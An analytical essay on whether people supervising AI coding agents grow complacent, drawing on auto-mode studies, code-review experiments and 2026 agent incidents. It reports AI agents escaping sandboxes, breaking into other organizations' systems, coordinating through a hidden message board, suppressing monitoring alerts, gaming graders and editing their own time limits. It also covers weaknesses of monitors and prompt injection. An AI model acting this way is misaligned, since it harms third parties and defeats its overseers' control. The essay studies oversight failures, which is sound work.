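Anthropic published these results in its announcement that auto mode would become the default for most individual and team subscribers. It had an interest in the outcome, since it also used the announcement to promote longer autonomous runs and to report that teams using auto mode complete about 25 percent more sets of code changes. An independent repetition would add more than a larger sample, because with over a thousand testers the sampling error on the 13.6 percent is already only about two percentage points either way.

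The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, so the low figure may partly reflect indifference to a practice project. Developers protecting their own work would probably do better. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

The decline from 17 to 5 percent is harder to interpret than the average. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so Anthropic never measured the same person's attention twice. Only testers who had already answered 50 prompts could be in the late group, and people who click quickly reach that number sooner. The late group may therefore have contained more people who were hasty from the start. Falling attention still plausibly explains part of the decline, since participants in Molloy and Parasuraman's flight simulation also missed a late failure more often than an early one.

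Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3 percent of prompts. If the testers behaved similarly, those who saw the dangerous command after 50 prompts were hardly more likely to refuse it than any other prompt.

Even so, real developers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match auto mode's 89 percent. The test may have suited auto mode, because auto mode looks for actions that the user did not ask for, and a dangerous command inserted from outside is an obvious example. An agent that goes slightly too far while trying to help is harder to judge. An earlier version of auto mode missed 17 percent of 52 real cases of that kind, and with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent.

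Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and both percentages are shares of flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, auto mode's percentage would be lower even if it prevented no harmful actions.

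### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Six months earlier, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) had given a more favourable account of how people supervise the same product. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 percent. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns (the work between one user message and the next), compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions.

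One reading is that users become less vigilant and stop checking after hundreds of harmless sessions, as the programmer in the opening example did. Anthropic thinks it more likely that they change how they supervise. Beginners approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it and step in when it goes wrong. The company argues that an overseer needs to be able to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action.

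The interruption figures only weakly support Anthropic's reading. Users who have turned prompts off can no longer answer no, so they have to interrupt the agent to object, and the total number of objections might not have risen. The reasons for interrupting also have little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 percent stopped an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other common reasons were that users had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Interrupting can also come too late, because an agent can finish deleting a database before anyone has time to stop it.

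Selection affects these figures too. The comparison covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it on February 18, 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. These users may have trusted the agent more from the start, or done work that suits long unattended runs. Anthropic adds that manual approval was the default, so some of the increase may come from people changing the settings to match preferences they already had.

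Some relaxation would have been reasonable, since sensible overseers would intervene less as a system improved. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Many mistakes are also easy to undo because programmers keep earlier versions of their files. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of actions were irreversible in a separate sample from agents that customers had built on its models, although Claude made the classifications.

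That estimate supports checking less often, but not turning off every check. At 0.8 percent, an agent that takes 500 actions in a day would take about four irreversible ones, and full auto-approval would let them all through. Deciding between the two readings would require measuring how many dangerous actions new and experienced users catch while supervising in their usual way, which neither of Anthropic's studies did.

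### Reviewing finished code

Users can also catch mistakes in the finished work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted independently of the companies that sell coding agents, examined 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the supplied tests fail in two others, and had a defect that the tests did not catch in the remaining two. The instructions explained that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

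Participants left 43 of 71 silent defects unfixed. In 34 of those 43 cases, or 79 percent, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than the required tests, but often chose a check that could not expose the defect, such as rerunning the supplied example. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's bill. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have revealed this, but asking the agent to check its own work might not have. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it.

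These people caught 39 percent of the defects or slightly more, compared with 13.6 percent in Anthropic's test, even though the defects were subtle. They had several minutes to examine each piece of code and had to hand it over as finished, while Anthropic's testers were answering one prompt among many.

The experiment also offers some evidence on how quickly correct work restores trust. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If the difference is real, participants clearly trusted the agent more than its record justified, because one correct task is almost no evidence that an agent has become reliable. But only six people produced the 11 later cases, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure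 than before one.

After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 percent in the first half to 51 percent in the second. Practice may account for part of the improvement. Their confidence hardly changed, so it was a poor guide to performance in both halves.

Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 other people, who described both sensible and careless ways of relaxing their checks. Some deliberately skipped checks on unimportant work. One student said that, when very busy, they might not notice they had stopped evaluating the AI's output.

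### Whether overseeing erodes the skills it needs

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse the longer people use agents, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's point that operators lose the skills they no longer use. An agent also leaves the person with a long series of approvals, which most people come to handle by habit, so they get out of practice at questioning what the system does.

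Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. AI developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate their systems. A tired user may approve a plan because its summary is confident and easy to skim. If developers count that approval as a success, training could make later summaries more confident and easier to skim, and users would examine them even less. This is a hypothesis, and they have not shown it happening in any coding agent.

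The evidence for lost skill is uneven. Some of it comes from outside programming, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and some comes from developers' own complaints of boredom. Dissanayake and colleagues' results support the part of the argument that says skill matters. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of silent defects and beginners fixed 17 percent, though the groups had only seven and six people. Frequent users of AI agents did no worse than infrequent users, but a single session can't show whether someone's skill has declined over several years.

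The slogan also combines two causes that need different remedies. Answering prompts for hours can tire people, and fewer prompts would help with that. Programming skill fades because the agent does the programming, so it would fade just as much if users saw no prompts.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will learn how far to trust agents as they did with search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorize as they happen. They add that agents are changing too fast for users' habits to keep up. The first argument is convincing for long, fast sequences of actions, but weaker for work that a user can inspect and undo afterwards, where the experienced users in Anthropic's data may already be adapting. Mitchell and colleagues also doubt that better explanations from the agent would solve the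 problem, because people seldom read explanations closely and a wrong explanation can increase misplaced trust.

Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, is also sceptical of repeated approval. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, which draws on an interview he gave to The Register, reports that he compares it to nursing in an emergency room. A nurse responds to every alarm on the first day, but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false alarms and eventually fails to respond to a real emergency. He says people who approve an agent's actions also start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

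Brandwine calls this normalization of deviance, but the nurse's behavior in his example is closer to complacency, because the hospital has not decided that alarms can go unanswered. Broad allow-rules fit Vaughan's idea better, at least in a company that requires approval for risky commands. A developer who permits every Python script has changed the standard, and the change stays in the settings file. If colleagues copy the file because nothing has gone wrong, the whole team has accepted the departure from the approval requirement.

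Amazon's alternative is what Brandwine calls "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, the logs record whom it acted for, and the person who deployed it is accountable for any damage, even if they didn't approve each step. Amazon also restricts what each agent can do. People set up agents far less often than they answer prompts, and accountability gives them a reason to do it carefully. It does less to keep them attentive afterwards. Some of Uber's operators, for example, used phones at the wheel despite the threat of dismissal.

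Amazon still uses human review. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that in March 2026 the company used a weekly technology meeting to investigate repeated failures of its retail website. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon then had senior engineers do additional reviews of changes made with AI help. Amazon said that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. These reviews are compatible with Brandwine's argument, since a senior engineer who examines a finished change makes far fewer decisions than a user who answers prompts all day.

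### Who watches the automated reviewer

Automated review is now replacing permission prompts as the usual safeguard on coding agents. The change may reduce human control less than it seems to, because, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out, an agent whose user approves everything as a formality already has more autonomy than the company's policy states. But someone still has to notice when the automated reviewer is wrong.

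In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent usually looks for a safer method when the reviewer blocks an action. The user takes over approvals after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Users can therefore learn about some of the blocks, but a harmful action that the reviewer wrongly allows looks like any other action until the damage appears.

A person who is only half paying attention adds little as a second check. In the test with 1,053 testers, auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused six of them. Together, auto mode and the testers would have stopped 89.6 percent of dangerous commands, compared with 89 percent for auto mode alone. If the testers' misses had been independent of auto mode's, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. They may have refused fewer because some commands looked harmless to both them and auto mode.

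Outside specialists can test a reviewer more thoroughly than its users can. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in records of real coding sessions for Anthropic, which used the successful ones to strengthen auto mode. Auto mode's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Tests like these can only measure the kinds of failure that the testers think of, and the results go out of date when the agent or the reviewer changes.

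Anthropic says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. It makes sense to reserve people's attention for such work, since people find dangerous items more reliably when those items are more common. But the user must then recognize in advance which tasks are high-stakes. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning unused lines of development in a project. The request sounds routine, but the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

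## AI developers and the agent incidents of 2026

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance" to the companies that build and sell AI systems. He argued that they treat the output of language models as reliable because trusting it has usually worked. The programmer Simon Willison recommended the essay on his weblog in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025), quoting Rehberger's claim that organizations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

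1. Language models do not follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker is involved. In an indirect prompt injection, for example, the attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads.
2. Companies nevertheless let models take actions with serious consequences.
3. Most of the time, nothing goes wrong.
4. Because nothing has gone wrong, companies lower their guard or stop having people check.
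5. They end up with less protection than the danger calls for, and mistake their good record for security.

The fourth step is the hardest to establish because it is a claim about causes. A company might drop human approval because customers want speed, or because it believes, as Anthropic says of auto mode, that an automated reviewer catches more than a human does.

The fifth step is better supported, because a record without successful attacks may contain very few attempts. Suppose an agent has completed 1,000 sessions safely, but attackers tried to manipulate it in only ten. The 95 percent upper bound on the success rate of an attack is then 26 percent, not the 0.3 percent that 1,000 failed attempts would give. This bound also assumes that future attackers will be no better than past ones.

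Willison had long worried that nobody could point to a case of prompt injection that had made headlines by causing real economic harm, and he wondered whether anyone would care about the problem without one. The incidents of 2026 made headlines, but in the main ones AI agents broke into other organizations' computers while developers were testing the agents, and no outside attacker was directing them. These incidents are therefore a better test of Rehberger's general claim about tolerated warnings than of his warning about prompt injection.

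The incidents also involve a standard that developers could depart from, which his argument lacks. Vaughan's engineers departed from their own standard, whereas a company that never required people to check a model's output has none to relax. The developers in these tests did have one, since they meant to keep the agents away from other people's systems. If the incidents followed Vaughan's cycle, there should be an earlier anomaly, a decision by someone with authority that it was acceptable, and a later decision that treated that acceptance as the baseline.

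### The long-running model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had already stopped using one model because of its behaviour. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 20, 2026) describes the model, which was designed to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff told it to post the results of one experiment only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model got out of its sandbox, a closed environment meant to block outside access, and posted the results publicly on GitHub, as the experiment's own instructions said to do. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem.

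OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access.

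After the first escape, OpenAI stopped using the model and changed both the model and its safeguards before resuming. This is good evidence against normalization, because OpenAI did not treat the escape as a precedent for accepting another.

The judgement of low severity is more open to question. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to kill every process it could on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. In another, it explored other machines without good reason and tried unsuccessfully to reach some of other employees' machines. These cases may well have been minor, but OpenAI does not explain how it graded their severity, and the fact that they ended harmlessly is a poor basis for the grade.

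OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access, but it does not give the number of sessions, so outsiders cannot judge how strong this evidence is. Meanwhile, it was adjusting the monitor to interrupt users less often. That is sensible if most interruptions are false alarms. A clean record could also lead the company to accept a lower standard when it makes such adjustments, though nothing OpenAI has published shows that this happened.

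### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. Agents in these tests escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, gives the dates of these events.

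| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Left messages for one another on an internal software server, then reached the internet | Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using this message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the server | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
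| July 4–7 | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found the takeover, shut the server down, rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 8–13 | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Reports no detection at the time |
| July 19–21 | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | Received an alert on July 19, linked its agents to Hugging Face on July 20 and told the public on July 21 |

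Anomalies preceded the break-in, and people at OpenAI saw some of them more than six weeks beforehand. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes them as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

The June 27 decision to let the test continue comes closest to an official acceptance. Responders had traced the alert to ExploitGym and knew that agents were using the server as a message board and to move through the network. OpenAI doesn't say why the on-call staff let the test continue. They may have expected a hacking test to set off hacking alarms, in which case the alert would have seemed routine, as frequent O-ring damage did to NASA. They may also have known too little to see the danger, because the administrator takeover wasn't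 discovered until July 5.

A single judgement by on-call staff is much weaker evidence of normalization of deviance than the O-ring record, in which NASA headquarters approved flights after formal reviews. OpenAI has published no rule, waiver or risk category that made the agents' behaviour acceptable.

The response in July is also a poor example of normalization. Responders treated the takeover as a security breach, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the server software's maker. But they repaired the server without addressing the agents' tendency to attack it. NASA had closed the 1983 foam loss issue in much the same way.

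According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. Responders had identified it eight days earlier, and another team had seen an agent using it in May. This fits Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy better than normalization of deviance, because leaders who did not know about the board could not have decided to tolerate it.

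Haste is another possible explanation, since the tests resumed two days after responders found the takeover. But OpenAI's report doesn't mention a deadline or pressure to finish, and it doesn't say who approved the restart or what they considered.

### How a departure can carry over without anyone accepting it

No published document shows a manager using the June decision as a precedent, but some of the earlier behaviour may have carried over through training. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for successful results, which makes the behaviour that produced them more likely. When OpenAI reviewed its training records after the incident, it found cases where agents had gone outside the intended limits and were still rewarded. Such behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the break-in.

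Some of the agents that set up a new message board on July 8 had been trained while the first board and the unauthorized internet access were available. OpenAI thinks rewards for improvised communication probably made this use of the server more likely. Rebuilding the server on July 6 could not undo the effects of that training.

Shuttle engineers had to examine each eroded O-ring and argue that it was safe, whereas an automated grader could reward an agent's departure from a rule without anyone knowing. The result can resemble normalization, because the next model starts out more likely to break the rule. But the remedy is different, because people can't reject a departure they never see. OpenAI says its earlier monitoring of models' written reasoning had concentrated on internal coding work, not on research runs such as these.

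Faulty tasks contributed too. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 percent), and some may have been impossible. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with an unsolvable task could succeed only by cheating, and OpenAI had given them a lot of time to try.

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But by its own account, more than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, the company had trained the main model to be persistent, and agents had been leaving messages since May. Thiokol had similarly attributed the O-ring damage of January 1985 to Florida's worst temperature change on record. OpenAI's response was much stronger than Thiokol's, but calling the combination rare could still lead people to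 underestimate the chance of it recurring.

### What the independent investigators could examine

At OpenAI's invitation, two researchers from METR, a research organization that tests AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at the company's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

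OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from one another, so someone assessing the tests might have counted each of the tens of thousands of runs as a separate trial. But once agents could share discoveries, one agent's escape could lead to hundreds of failures. A long record of isolated runs is therefore weak evidence of how agents will behave when they can communicate.

Messages from other agents also drew some agents away from their assigned tasks, according to OpenAI. This partly resembles the danger described in Rehberger's essay, because text from an untrusted source changed what a model did, though the source was another agent rather than an attacker.

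The two reports differ on the agents' purpose. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, and that stealing answers was secondary. This matters for prevention because hiding the answers would not stop agents from investigating the scorer.

The independent report contains almost nothing about normalization. The investigators concentrated on July 7 to 13, and the terms of their review excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation and response. All the evidence about who saw the warnings and what they decided therefore comes from OpenAI.

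OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR states that the company removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what is disclosed in the text. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called the terms extremely restrictive and asked for the access and editorial independence that the NTSB has.

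METR has since called for independent root cause investigations in which investigators can run the models involved, search the training data and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Interviews would be the most useful for testing Rehberger's claim. Much of what is known about the O-ring decisions comes from testimony to the Rogers Commission, and no comparable testimony about June 27 is public.

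### Breaches that may have gone unseen

Anthropic's incidents look less like normalization of deviance. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that the company disclosed the breaches on July 30 and that they happened during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. One of the models involved also published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems.

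If nobody at Anthropic noticed the breaches before July, nobody could have reviewed or accepted them. The incidents would then show a mistake in setting up the tests and a failure to detect its effects. Complacency could explain that failure if staff checked less because earlier tests had gone well, but nothing in the public account shows how closely they watched at first or whether they watched less closely later.

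An assessor who looked at Anthropic's tests in June might have recorded several months without a breach. But if the checks could not have detected a breach, that record would have been no evidence of containment.

Meta gave a similar explanation in August. According to an Associated Press item carried by SHOOTonline, one of Meta's models hacked another company after a "misconfiguration" in a cybersecurity test by Irregular, a contractor. One misconfigured test is an accident, but misconfiguration would be a less adequate explanation if a developer had seen the same mistake before and allowed similar tests to continue. Nothing in Meta's statement indicates that this happened.

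According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026. This happened before the Hugging Face break-in, but it could have served as a warning only if OpenAI knew about it at the time. The article does not give the date of discovery. If OpenAI found out only after July, the case is evidence of poor detection, and the company cannot have used it as a precedent for continuing.

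### Pauses and disclosures as counter-evidence

After July 20, OpenAI did much more than fix the immediate fault and resume testing, which is probably all that an organization that had fully normalized its agents' escapes would have done. It blocked ExploitGym from running, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main model and the models derived from it. Axios reported in late August that the company was also delaying the release of its next model, Astra, while it re-evaluated its safety practices. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* links its work on stronger safeguards to both the break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach the company's critical threshold for cyber capability.

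Pausing after serious harm is weaker evidence against normalization of deviance than it appears. NASA stopped flying for more than two years after Challenger and still came to accept foam strikes, one of which destroyed Columbia. Normalization concerns how people treat anomalies that seem harmless. OpenAI's earlier pause of the long-running model is therefore stronger evidence, because staff stopped it over behaviour that had done little visible damage. Other staff let an ExploitGym run continue after an alert, however, which suggests that no single attitude governed both decisions.

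Disclosure is also mixed evidence. Publishing a detailed list of missed warnings makes it harder for a company to treat them as normal, and OpenAI volunteered much of the detail. But its first disclosure was not entirely voluntary. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on July 16, and its investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence by the time OpenAI contacted the company on July 20.

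OpenAI has also changed its rule for responding to alerts, and now expects on-call teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, the reverse of what Thiokol's engineers faced. OpenAI also claims that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they did not stop the test when a tool alerted them on June 27, two weeks before the break-in.

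### The official inquiries

US officials have focused on OpenAI's decision to continue testing. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley called it reckless to keep testing after OpenAI had detected the behaviour, and gave the company until October 1 to answer 16 questions. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, 15 states have demanded more information.

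California sued OpenAI on November 16. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Rob Bonta blames "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety". An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. If other laboratories have the same problem, the fault is less likely to be peculiar to OpenAI. That would not rule out normalization of deviance, because a whole industry can come to accept the same departures from safety standards.

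Bonta's explanation resembles the early view of the Challenger disaster that Vaughan later rejected. No court had tested the complaint's allegations when IBTimes UK reported on it, so they are not yet enough to establish whether OpenAI continued because of pressure, ignorance or growing tolerance.

The complaint's most important new claim is that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report that relays NBC News, the complaint says OpenAI had made only 27 of the cases public.

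These cases would be strong evidence for Rehberger's argument if OpenAI's managers knew about dozens of them before July and let testing continue because none had done serious harm. If the company found most of them afterwards, while searching old records, they would show how much its monitoring had missed. OpenAI did search the records of millions of training and test runs, but the press accounts of the complaint don't include how many of the 80 cases it found that way.

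Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says that, according to Bonta, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting the problem. Its response could be a clearer test of its standards than the July pauses, because it can no longer claim to be unaware of the danger. The test is whether it restricted those agents until it had fixed the problem or let them keep working because they had done no visible harm.

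## Measures that keep people checking

Measures against complacency are meant to restore attention, and researchers have tested several of them in experiments. Measures against normalization of deviance control who may change a standard and what evidence they need. These are much harder to test because researchers cannot randomly assign space agencies to different rules.

### Giving the task back to people

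Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, temporarily returned an automated task to manual control. Participants completed three 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation in which software monitored the engine while they did two other tasks by hand. Halfway through the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been missing too many of the software's failures took over. Control groups never did. All groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes, but both groups that used manual control caught significantly more afterwards.

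Morrison's *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (1993), a collection of US Navy research, includes an early account of an experiment with this design. Its 18 participants, none of them pilots, detected about 35 percent of failures before the period of manual control. Afterwards, the two groups that could take over detected an average of about 62 percent. The benefit faded with time, but a second period of manual control renewed it in a follow-up experiment. Experienced pilots also improved.

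During a manual spell, people miss faults that the software would have caught. Non-pilots working by hand in a related experiment detected a little over 75 percent of faults. If the software catches 87.5 percent, as in the more reliable condition of the 1993 simulation, and an overseer notices 35 percent of the faults it misses, together they catch 91.9 percent. Ten minutes of manual work therefore lowers detection by about 17 percentage points for that period. Raising the overseer's detection rate to 62 percent adds only 3.4 points afterwards. That improvement would have to last 50 minutes to make up for this, and the experiment ended after 40 with the benefit already fading.

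When software catches only 56.25 percent of faults, people do slightly better by hand than with the software. Periods of manual work therefore do the least harm where the automation is poor. Where it is good, they lead to more missed faults, so it makes more sense to hold them in a simulator or at times when a missed fault does no harm.

Frequent switching can also hurt performance. In another experiment in Morrison's collection, a tracking task switched between people and software three to ten times in 20 minutes, and people performed worse with more switches. The decline looked smaller when participants chose when to switch, but the analysis was preliminary.

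Designers can also automate less. In a simulated air traffic control task, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) found that people with a lower degree of automation were faster to resolve the conflicts it missed (*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*). But less automation means more work for the operator while everything functions normally.

### Letting people see the automation fail

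Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared only warning people that an automated aid could fail with also letting them experience its failures. They trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. The aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of them, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter gave feedback to make sure they knew.

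In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 percent failed to notice in time, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced such failures in training. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, 22 percent of the first group and 18 percent of the second failed to notice in time. Each group had at most 12 people, so these percentages are rough, but the first group seems to have learned about as much from one real miss as the second had from training.

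The training did not help with a different kind of failure. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74 percent of the students ordered the wrong repair, and the share was almost the same in both groups. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues cite, people who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look harder for faults while the aid was silent. Trainers therefore have to include every kind of failure they want people to catch, which is impossible for kinds nobody has thought of.

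Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias. Training can at least affect how much people check, and checking helped in the student experiment. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had looked up 89 percent of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49 percent among those who followed it. But a fifth of those who followed it had looked at everything they needed to prove it wrong, so extra checking is only a partial remedy. The students were also tested on the same day as their training, and the memory of a failure may not keep people alert a year later.

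### Planting failures to find

Airports test their baggage screeners with a system called threat image projection. It adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the images of some passengers' bags, typically 1 to 4 percent of them. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had projected one. If the screener lets a bag with a projected threat through, the system records a miss. Screeners see more threats as a result, and they get feedback that real threats are too rare to provide.

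Planted items also measure the detection rate, which a clean log cannot do, because the organization knows how many there were to find. Suppose a company plants 100 dangerous commands among the permission prompts its programmers see, and they refuse 40. Their detection rate is about 40 percent, give or take ten points. If they found nothing harmful among 10,000 real prompts, the upper bound on the share of harmful ones is

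3/(10,000 × 0.4) = 0.075 percent

or 0.1 percent if the true detection rate is 30 percent. Without the planted commands, the company might have assumed that its programmers caught everything and put the bound at 0.03 percent.

This calculation depends on how closely planted failures match real ones. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested this with four years of records from one European airport, covering 1.2 million projected images and 728 screeners. They compared screeners' scores on the projected images with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79 percent of these items. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had roughly 1.5 times the odds of finding the item in a covert test, enough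 to raise a detection rate of 79 percent to about 85 percent.

The scores can thus separate stronger screeners from weaker ones, but they overstate how many real threats either would find, since screeners caught a larger share of the projected images than of the smuggled items. Judging one person fairly also takes many images. In the early years, about 100 gave a rough indication. To reach the precision that testing experts prefer when a score affects someone's job, a screener needed 357 images in the first half-year and 728 in the last, more than anyone had seen. By then most scores were so high that they hardly distinguished one screener from another.

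Some of the fake threats planted in X-ray images of baggage are easy to recognize. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 images with planted threats. After adjusting for how they had chosen the images, the researchers estimated that 34 percent contained a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 percent of images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8 percent of those projected onto bags. Screeners who learn to spot the flaws may start looking for those instead of for weapons.

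The feedback can also mislead screeners. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who sees only projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no projection. They recommend keeping covert tests for this reason and because projected images cannot test how well staff search bags by hand. A screener can also raise a score based only on hits by flagging too many bags, and no one could tell from the airport's records how often that happened.

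Evidence that planted items measure attention is stronger than evidence that they improve it. Scores rose over the four years, but screeners may just have become familiar with the images, and the study had no comparison group working without projection. Threats still appeared in only 2.9 percent of images at this airport, and laboratory studies reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that detection suffers at about that rate. Anthropic's test with 1,053 coding testers measured detection too, but it planted only one dangerous command per person, so it also could not show whether regular planting would improve detection.

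### Making standards harder to relax

NASA's engineers had already noticed the eroded O-rings and the missing foam, so none of these exercises would have grounded the shuttle. The engineers lacked a limit that would stay fixed no matter how many flights returned safely. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted NASA to adjust its design standards "only under the most rigorous, safety-driven process". OpenAI's new 30-minute deadline for ruling out a serious alert is such a limit.

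A limit must also be set where the system it restrains can't change it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test by the company Sakana AI of an agent built to run scientific experiments. The company had set a maximum running time, and when experiments exceeded it, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

Fixed limits stop too much work if they cover too many anomalies. Foam came off on most shuttle flights, and a rule that stopped work after every anomaly would have left NASA unable to fly. An organization can sustain automatic stops for only a short list of anomalies, and it has to choose the list before it knows which ones matter.

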